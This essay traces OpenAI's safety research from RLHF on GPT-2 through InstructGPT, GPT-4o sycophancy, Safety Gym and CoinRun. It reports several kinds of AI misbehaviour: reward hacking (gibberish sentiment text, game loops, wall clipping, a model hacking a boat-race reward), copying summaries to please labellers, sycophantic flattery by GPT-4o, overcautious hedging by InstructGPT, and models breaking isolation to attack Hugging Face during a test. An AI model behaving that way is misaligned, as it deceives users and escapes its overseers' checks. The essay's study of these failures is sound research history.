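Amplification and debate both depend on people and AI systems exchanging questions, answers and objections in words. Until 2019, however, OpenAI's safety team had published results on learned rewards only for games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues including Amodei, Christiano and Irving, applied learned rewards to text. The researchers started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). GPT-2 could already continue a text plausibly, and they wanted to train it to write what people prefer.

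### Why the safety team turned to language

People express complicated values mostly in words, but simulated robot tasks and Atari games don't involve language. OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". In text, people can reward a criterion such as "don't lie", and amplification and debate would need the same tools. Ziegler and colleagues also gave a capability reason for using RL, which can correct some of the mistakes that a model trained only to imitate human text makes when it writes on its own.

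Christiano had planned the move to language models two years earlier. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, he recalled that he had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. His colleague Alec Radford helped him build a first attempt in mid-2017, but the language models of the time were too weak to justify scaling it up. Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain, and started a larger team for it in 2018.

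This is a recollection, but Irving's slides from April 2019 are consistent with it. In them, he described the job of his team, Reflection, as learning what people want by asking them questions. He also warned that direct human feedback might stop working for systems above human level, in which case AI systems would have to help with the supervision. So the safety team saw feedback on text as groundwork for amplification and debate, and it made these plans before OpenAI had a product to sell.

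### From video clips to text

The training loop was much the same as in 2017. Contractors from the company Scale AI read a prompt and four possible continuations and picked the best one. Because reading a long article takes time, having them choose among four continuations used that time better than having them choose between two. The reward model learned from these choices using the 2017 comparison formula, extended to four options. In an earlier version, people rated each text from 1 to 10, but their scores drifted as the model improved and the raters got used to better writing.

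Judging text requires understanding language, so the researchers built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer that outputs a single number. They trained a separate copy to generate text. They tried to combine the two in one network but failed, because the reward model was trained on at most 60,000 human choices, while the text-generating model was trained on 2 million texts.

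The most important addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The writer maximizes

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text the model writes, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. The original model would write *y* with probability *ρ*(*y*|*x*), and the model in training writes it with probability *π*(*y*|*x*). The constant *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If both models are equally likely to write *y*, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty.

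Suppose training has made a summary a thousand times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. The researchers set *β* to 0.1 for news articles, so the summary loses 0.69 points of reward, and to 0.03 for Reddit posts, where it loses 0.21. A deduction of 0.69 is substantial because they had scaled the scores so that the original model's texts had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

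Averaged over everything the trained model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal model under this objective can be written down exactly:

*π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *ρ*(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

The ideal model adjusts the original model's probabilities to favour texts with higher scores. If the original model is equally likely to write two texts and one scores a point higher, the ideal model is 2.7 times as likely to write that one when *β* is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when *β* is 0.1.

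The penalty preserves some variety in the model's text and keeps it coherent and on topic, which the labellers on the style tasks were not asked to judge. It also keeps the text close to the kind on which the reward model is reliable. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test with an automatic score for positive sentiment, the model engaged in reward hacking, writing useless strings that scored highly, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a more readable example from Christiano, in which OpenAI trained a model too hard on positive sentiment and it steered every prompt towards a wedding party.

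Ziegler and colleagues also expected distributional shift to impair the reward model as the language model changed, as it had in Pong. Besides using the penalty, they kept collecting human choices during training, as in the Atari work. Collecting these extra choices made no difference on the style tasks, but labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries about 65% of the time over those from a model trained only on choices among GPT-2's own texts.

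### Good results on style

For the style tasks, the model continued a short excerpt from a book for about 24 tokens. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. They preferred models trained on 5,000 of these choices per task to the original model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

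The researchers also trained a model on an automatic sentiment score learned from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time. This is good evidence that an automatic score can be a poor substitute for asking people.

OpenAI ran a test with a simulated rater based on the same automatic score, as in 2017. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the score.

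### Summaries that copied

Summarization was harder. The researchers used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, along with Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and collected 60,000 human choices for each main model. Three labellers then judged each pair of summaries for 1,024 news articles and 1,024 Reddit posts. The table shows the share of texts for which most labellers preferred the trained model's summary.

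| Trained model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which is surprisingly high for a 2019 model. The last row shows that something was wrong, because they liked it even better when a program simply copied the opening of the text. The trained model also mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It was selective about what it copied and almost never started with a greeting, but GPT-2 without this training also skipped greetings, so that can't be credited to the reward model.

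The one advantage of copying is accuracy. When the researchers checked summaries for unsupported statements, the model that copied had made none in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. The model trained on human-written summaries managed only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so a model that copied was partly doing what the researchers had asked.

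Labellers rejected the human-written summaries even though the researchers found them accurate and better at conveying the main message. OpenAI's explanation was that labellers wanted to work quickly, and it is much quicker to see that a sentence comes from the article than to check a paraphrase. On a sample of Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time (the paper's main text gives 46%). Guessing would give 25%. Labels came back within about 30 minutes so that training could continue, which left little time for quality control, and the team often noticed bad data only after a run had ended.

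Of the five accident problems, this is mainly a scalable oversight problem, though it also counts as reward hacking. This time the people supplying the oversight themselves relied on an easily checked signal, and the model learned their shortcut. As with the robot gripper in 2017, more labels of the same quality would only have reinforced the mistake.

### The sign error

During the project, someone reorganized the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. As a result, the model in effect maximized −*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]. It was trained to write natural English that labellers would dislike as much as possible.

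During one training run for the sentiment task in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce text that labellers would rate poorly. Their instructions said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run was over. They suggested letting any labeller stop the training, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord.

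The incident was an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined the term, because it was caused by a wrong objective, but it doesn't exactly fit any of the paper's five problems. Scalable oversight comes closest, because people could have recognized the failure immediately but had no way to stop it. Amodei and colleagues had listed software bugs among the causes of reward hacking, but they meant bugs that an agent finds and exploits, and this model didn't exploit any. The incident also shows that changing one sign is enough to make a reward model that has learned what people find offensive usable for producing offensive text.

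### From better summaries to InstructGPT

The Reflection team returned to summaries the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They collected labellers' choices between pairs of summaries in large batches, trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries reached 43%.

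After the labels improved, the reward model was the remaining weakness. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the original model, so that each could optimize the learned reward further than the last. People who judged the results found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

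In 2022 OpenAI offered customers models trained with this method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT models' answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The RL training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

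Some of the earlier problems persisted in InstructGPT. It sometimes hedged when a question had a simple answer, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. They also acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a small group of contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

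### Sycophancy and the state of the method in 2026

RLHF is now standard. Diogo Almeida, one of InstructGPT's main authors, estimated in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) that roughly 100% of language-model use involves models trained this way. OpenAI combines RLHF with rewards for correct answers, for safety and for following its written rules of behaviour.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal,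 which had limited sycophancy.

This is the copying problem on a far larger scale. Users tend to approve of agreement, as labellers had approved of copied sentences, and in both cases the model learned the easiest way to win approval. In 2019 the researchers read the summaries and trusted their own judgment over the labellers'. In 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Its diagnosis was early, and the update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the work on InstructGPT, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

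Irving expects supervision to get harder. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that the reassuring evidence about current models comes from training systems that are still below human level in many ways. He said this could change suddenly once systems are no longer below human level. He made the same point about direct human feedback in his 2019 slides.

### Safety work or product work?

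The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, led people worried about advanced AI to disagree about RLHF. If RLHF made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, the safety team may have sped up the AI development it wanted to make safe.

Christiano defended the work in his 2023 post. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. He argued that someone had to build the basic method before anyone could study its failures or build debate on top of it. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

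One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had drawn an extra $10 billion or so into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT was also a free chatbot that anyone could use, built on a better model, and that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought human-level AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks.

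Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety team's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano disagreed with both points, arguing that doing something sooner has effects of its own and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits before judging the overall effect to be negative.

OpenAI's own data support the critics on the value of imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that, about 73% of the time, labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on example answers. That is a clear advantage, although a preference rate doesn't measure how many customers the advantage brought in. The critics' case is weaker on ChatGPT as a whole, because so much else had changed since GPT-3 that nobody can isolate RLHF's contribution.

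The 2019 work fits the description of safety research better than that of product work. The safety team had planned the project since 2017, and it reported the models' copying and obscene text alongside its successes. By 2022, the safety and product purposes had merged. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as alignment research tested on real customers, and argued that companies won't adopt a safety method unless it is cheap and useful.

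Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on the harder work that RLHF was supposed to make possible, and that work has progressed slowly. Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that he was still building up towards debate. Four years later, debate is still experimental, although nearly every chatbot uses RLHF.

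## Safety Gym and constrained reinforcement learning

Better rewards don't make training itself safe. An agent that learns from human feedback still has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and some may do harm before anyone can correct it. Amodei had shown a video on safe exploration in his 2017 talk about Universe, but OpenAI's main work on the problem came almost three years later. In November 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed a standard way to state safety requirements, introduced a suite of test environments called Safety Gym, and compared five algorithms on it.

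RL had succeeded mostly in simulators, where a crash does no damage. Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, because good simulators would be hard to build for very complex systems and for systems that interact with people. The accidents they had in mind ranged from robots that injure people to recommender systems that show users extremist content.

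### A limit instead of a fine

OpenAI explained the proposal with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL the designer sets the fine before training and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

In an invented example, a careful car completes 20 trips a day without a collision, and a reckless one completes 30 trips with two collisions. If each trip earns $10 and each collision brings a $40 fine, the careful car earns $200 and the reckless one $220. Any fine above $50 would make careful driving more profitable, but if the fare rises to $15, the fine has to exceed $75. A designer can't work out the right fine in advance without knowing what the agent will learn to do.

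In constrained RL, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Formally, the problem is to

maximize *J<sub>r</sub>*(*π*) subject to *J<sub>c</sub>*(*π*) ≤ *d*

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *J<sub>r</sub>* is its expected total reward, *J<sub>c</sub>* is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit on that cost. Costs are separate from rewards and count unsafe events. A designer can set several costs, each with its own limit.

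Fixed penalties cause trouble in practice. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the zone, while a penalty of 5 kept it mostly inside but it never learned to earn any reward.

### What the robots have to avoid

Each Safety Gym environment gives a robot a task. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The robot must reach a series of goal positions, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Every combination of robot and task has an empty version for debugging and two versions with dangers, the second of which is much more crowded. That makes 18 environments with constraints and nine without.

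The robot can incur costs in five ways:

- entering a hazard, a marked circle on the ground that doesn't physically block it
- touching or moving a vase, a small block that stands for something fragile (and recalls the side-effects experiment proposed in 2016)
- touching a pillar, which is fixed in place
- pressing the wrong button
- touching a gremlin, an object that moves around quickly

The environment's layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a path. In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, and the cost limit *d* was 25 per episode.

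Ray and colleagues also proposed a measure of harm during training, the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a run that averages a cost of 25 per episode has a cost rate of 0.025. They acknowledged that a steady agent can have the same cost rate as one that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour.

Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps. At a cost rate of 0.025, an agent makes unsafe contact on 250,000 of those steps and still meets the requirement. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the number is 2.5 million. This may be tolerable if the contact only scuffs furniture, but not if it injures people. Ray and colleagues recognized part of the problem, writing that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.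 They thought agents with a memory of past events or a model of their environment were more promising.

### Two ways to enforce the limit

The Lagrangian method, a classic technique for optimization under constraints, treats the fine as a number *λ* that changes during training. The agent maximizes *J<sub>r</sub>* − *λJ<sub>c</sub>*, and after each update the algorithm sets

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *α*(*J<sub>c</sub>* − *d*))

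where *α* controls how fast the fine moves. If *α* is 0.01, the limit is 25 and the agent incurs a cost of 75 per episode, *λ* rises by 0.5. After four such updates it has gone from 0 to 2, and each unsafe step cancels out two points of reward. The fine falls again only once costs drop below 25.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes a new penalty from scratch at every update. It looks for the change in policy that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the predictions come from the old policy's experience. If the agent exceeds the limit and no permitted change can bring it back under, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

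CPO was the first general method of its kind with a guarantee for every step of training. In theory, the new policy's cost is at most

*d* + √(2*δ*) *γε* / (1 − *γ*)²

where *δ* is the largest allowed distance between the old and new policies, *γ* is a factor just below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and *ε* measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in the worst situation. This can be very loose. If *δ* is 0.01, *γ* is 0.99 and *ε* is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the highest possible total under that discounting is 100, so the guarantee would rule out nothing. The case for CPO therefore rested mainly on experiments.

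### Results on Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues combined the Lagrangian method with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO. John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, had led the work on both algorithms. They compared these versions with CPO and with plain PPO and TRPO, which ignore the safety constraints. The table shows each algorithm's average results over three runs in each of the 18 environments, as fractions of plain PPO's.

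| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

Return is the total reward per episode at the end of training. Violation counts only the cost above the limit, divided by plain PPO's excess over the same limit. For example, if the limit is 25 and plain PPO ends with a cost of 65 per episode, its excess is 40. An agent with a cost of 45 has an excess of 20, so its violation score is 20/40, or 0.5.

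The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of plain PPO's reward. CPO earned much more but removed less than half of the excess cost. Under the paper's ranking rule, any agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it, so CPO's higher return doesn't make up for exceeding the limit.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 56.5% of plain PPO's return with Point but only 5.4% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned no return with Doggo. Plain PPO could train Doggo to walk and do its tasks, but none of the constrained algorithms could train it to do so safely. CPO's excess cost on Doggo was slightly higher than plain PPO's.

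### Why CPO lost its lead

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO generally enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method without sacrificing reward. The Lagrangian agents usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout it. For instance, when one agent learned to run, its constraint costs rose sharply before the penalty had time to adjust. OpenAI said in 2019 that the new comparison had overturned this result, even though Achiam was an author of both papers.

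Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximations, which they inferred were less accurate in Safety Gym because its environments were harder than those CPO had been tested in before. Another possible reason is that they left out a safety margin used in the 2017 version. A second model predicted the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and the algorithm added this to the cost. Achiam and colleagues had found that the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. But CPO had nearly satisfied its constraints in 2017 even without the margin, so the omission is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

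They also tuned each algorithm by hand and warned that none of the results showed the best it could do. Later evidence is less one-sided. *Saute RL* (2022) introduced a different method and tested the older ones on a task called Car Goal, where average costs were nearly equal, at 16.75 for CPO and 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The safest conclusion from Safety Gym is that CPO's results did not justify its extra complexity.

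### Whether constraints only move the problem

One objection to constrained RL is that someone still has to write the cost function. A designer who forgets to mention vases in the reward can just as easily forget them in the costs, and the agent will still break them. Constrained RL would then only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function. This objection was especially relevant at OpenAI, where the safety team had spent two years replacing hand-written rewards with human judgments.

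Ray and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that the two approaches are compatible, since people's comparisons can train a cost function as well as a reward model. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and transfer to new tasks, and would help agents meet them more reliably. For example, a cost for hitting a person applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

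The argument about transfer is persuasive for general rules, such as not hitting people. It is weaker for rules that depend on the job, such as which button not to press, and the paper tests neither kind. Ray and colleagues wrote every cost in Safety Gym by hand and left combining constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback to future work. Constraints solve the narrower problem of choosing the size of a penalty once someone has decided what to penalize.

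### How the suite compares with the 2016 proposal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had asked for a broad set of pitfalls that a clever agent could predict but not memorize. Safety Gym's changing layouts make the pitfalls hard to memorize. The dangers are also predictable, perhaps too predictable, because the robot's simulated lidar, a sensor that measures the direction and distance of objects, has a separate channel for each kind of object. The robot therefore never has to work out what it is looking at.

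Safety Gym lacks the variety that Amodei and colleagues wanted, which was a set of conceptually distinct catastrophes, both physical and abstract. Nearly all its dangers are things a robot shouldn't touch or enter, and the closest to an abstract one is pressing the wrong button. None of them is a catastrophe, since an unsafe contact adds 1 to a running total and the episode continues. In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues were worried about actions that destroy an agent or trap it in a state it can't leave.

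The two papers also differ on methods. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketched six broad approaches to safe exploration, including learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation and asking a person before risky actions, but gave constraints one sentence. Three years later, Amodei and his new co-authors wanted to make constraints the field's standard and rejected two ideas from the earlier list. They argued that measures of risk based on a single reward mix up safety with success at the task, and that safety shouldn't be defined as never doing anything irreversible, because some irreversible actions are good.

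Safety Gym was clearly work on the agenda. Ray and colleagues cited the 2016 paper and named one of its problems, safe exploration, in their title. Amodei took part, and they measured harm during learning as well as at the end. They also suggested using Safety Gym to study distributional shift, by moving a trained agent to an environment where either the task or the safety rules had changed, but not both. They didn't run those experiments.

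### The end of the Safe Exploration team

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), an early follow-up, addressed the tendency of Lagrangian training to overshoot. The penalty *λ* depends on the sum of past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds the safety limit. By the time the agent is back within the limit, the penalty is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The penalty then falls until the agent exceeds the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

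Badly tuned controllers produce the same pattern, as when a thermostat keeps making a room too hot and then too cold. Stooke and colleagues borrowed engineers' standard remedy, PID control, in which the fine also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast costs are rising. This damped the swings and gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time. They illustrated it on one Doggo task with a cost limit of 200, eight times the limit in the original experiments. *Saute RL* found no significant difference in its own tests between the PID version and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning.

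Stooke and Achiam listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as affiliations, and the paper appears to be the last in OpenAI's line of work on constrained RL. Achiam's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ends its account of the research with that paper. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Alex Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke for "the work we did together on the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI". The past tense suggests that the team no longer existed, or at least that he had left it.

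Achiam acknowledged the limits of the research in his closing chapter, "Epilogues", which doesn't mention the team. He called Safety Gym's hazards "crude representations of hazards that arise in robotics". He considered the suite useful for testing a learning algorithm but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. He wrote that even the best constrained RL algorithm won't make an AI system give correct medical advice if nobody has assembled correct medical data and ways to test against it.

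Achiam thought most AI safety researchers knew too little about how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers work. These engineers identify hazards early, turn them into explicit requirements, and check the whole system, because components that work correctly can still interact in ways that cause accidents. He saw constrained RL as a partial attempt to bring explicit safety requirements into machine learning. He now wanted hazard analyses, datasets and tests for particular uses of AI, a very different programme from finding better algorithms for simulated robots.

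OpenAI has since archived the Safety Gym code and expects no further updates. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* reports the same for the accompanying algorithms. Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Achiam stayed and, according to his website, *Just Josh*, became Head of Mission Alignment and then, in February 2026, Chief Futurist.

OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped this line of research after 2020, though it doesn't appear to have announced the decision or given a reason. No single piece of evidence is conclusive, since laboratories also archive code for finished projects and people change jobs for many reasons. An OpenAI advertisement for a technical lead in safety research lists RLHF, adversarial training and robustness but not safe exploration, which is even weaker evidence because the list only gives examples. The lack of any later paper in the series is stronger evidence,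 because in November 2019 OpenAI was advertising for people to work on safe exploration.

Other groups carried on with the benchmark. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) called Safety Gym the most famous library of its kind but pointed out that it had no drones or robot arms, no tasks such as chasing or defending, and only simple collision physics. GUARD, which they built at Carnegie Mellon University partly from OpenAI's code, offers eight constrained and unconstrained algorithms for comparison. Another successor, Safety-Gymnasium, came out at a leading machine learning conference in 2023. Its code was last changed in February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* page from about October 2025. A third suite, Bullet-Safety-Gym, is itself archived, with a note, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym* page, that directs users to Safety-Gymnasium.

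### Exploration by software agents in 2025 and 2026

Safe exploration mattered less once OpenAI turned from robots to text, because a language model that writes a bad summary during training harms nobody. It matters again now that language models operate websites and other software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, warns developers never to train a web agent on a live site, because exploration could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." It recommends training on a copy of the site or with a mock back end, and allows risky actions on a live system only with a person's approval.

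This is much closer to the simulation and human oversight suggested in 2016 than to Safety Gym's cost limits. Developers can build usable copies of websites, at least, so the move to real-world training that Ray and colleagues expected is not inevitable. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Reversibility has also returned as a practical concern. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions by whether someone can undo them. Asking for approval before irreversible actions avoids Ray and colleagues' objection, because a person can still allow one that is worth taking.

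The idea of separating danger from reward has also survived. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model plans a route through a small test environment and receives a warning with no explanation when it does something unsafe, much like Safety Gym's cost of 1. After several attempts, the model reflects on the warnings and writes a rule, such as that entering certain squares from the north is dangerous. The median number of warnings fell to zero in all five environments with Claude Sonnet and in four with Gemini 3 Flash. When the model had only rewards to reflect on, its first attempts at the miniature boat race were safe, but it then used its reflections to hack the reward.

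## CoinRun and Procgen: was the generalization work safety work?

In 2018 and 2019, while the safety team worked on human feedback and safe exploration, other researchers at OpenAI studied how agents perform on game levels they have never played. OpenAI published this work as research on generalization, though it resembles both the problem of distributional shift and the transfer experiments that Amodei had planned for Universe, partly with safety in mind. Whether it counts as safety work depends on what the experiments measured.

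### Sonic and the replacement for Universe

In April 2018 OpenAI released Gym Retro, a platform of console games, and opened a contest on it. *Retro Contest* (2018) described the platform as a second attempt at Universe's goal of a large collection of environments. OpenAI blamed Universe's poor results on its asynchronous design and its unreliable reading of the game's state from the screen. Gym Retro runs each game in an emulator, a program that imitates an old console, and reads the score directly from the console's memory. In May *Gym Retro* (2018) announced that the collection had grown to over 1,000 games.

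*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and reserved 11 of them for testing. An agent could train on the other 47 for any length of time. It then got 1 million steps on each test level, about 18 hours of play, and its score was the average over all its attempts on the test levels. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

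An agent trained only on the test levels with the RL algorithm PPO averaged 1,489 points. With pretraining on the 47 training levels, it averaged 3,128. Pretraining helped a second algorithm, Rainbow, much less, raising its average from 2,749 to 2,969. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour, averaged 7,438. A simple script that ignored the screen and replayed its best runs scored 1,904, more than PPO without pretraining.

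The contest didn't change this much. According to OpenAI's follow-up post, *Retro Contest: Results* (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions. OpenAI tested the ten best on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The winner scored 4,692, while OpenAI's pretrained PPO agent scored 4,070.

Gym Retro also produced more examples of reward hacking. In *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, agents got stuck in loops that kept earning points, and a Sonic agent learned to slip through walls. OpenAI connected the loops to its earlier post about the boat race, but it did not connect the agents' trouble with new levels to accidents.

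### CoinRun's generated levels

Agents struggled to generalize from so few Sonic levels, which made progress hard to measure. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) therefore introduced CoinRun, a much simpler game with a practically unlimited supply of levels. A program generates each level from one of about 4.3 billion numbers, called seeds. The levels differ in length, height and obstacles, but the character always starts at the far left and a single coin always lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

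The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 episodes on unseen levels without further learning. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that the agents completed and the generalization gap, which is the percentage of training levels completed minus the percentage of unseen levels completed. The small network is a design that RL researchers commonly used for Atari games, and the larger one is a deeper design called IMPALA.

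| Training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Small network, gap | Larger network, unseen levels | Larger network, gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
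| 16,000 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

An agent trained on only 100 levels played each of them roughly 20,000 times. It completed over 99% of them but only two thirds of the unseen ones, so it had partly learned those particular levels instead of the game, which is called overfitting. With more training levels, the small network's gap between training and unseen levels shrank, partly because its performance on the training levels fell from 99.5% with 100 levels to 89.2% with 16,000. The larger network, IMPALA, stayed near 98% or above on its training levels throughout. A still larger version of IMPALA did better, though the researchers noticed diminishing returns beyond that size.

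They then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried regularization techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Penalizing large weights in the network helped more than dropout, which switches off random parts of it during training. Covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles also helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped most. The researchers added it either by replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones or by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied. Combining three of the other techniques was only slightly better than using one.

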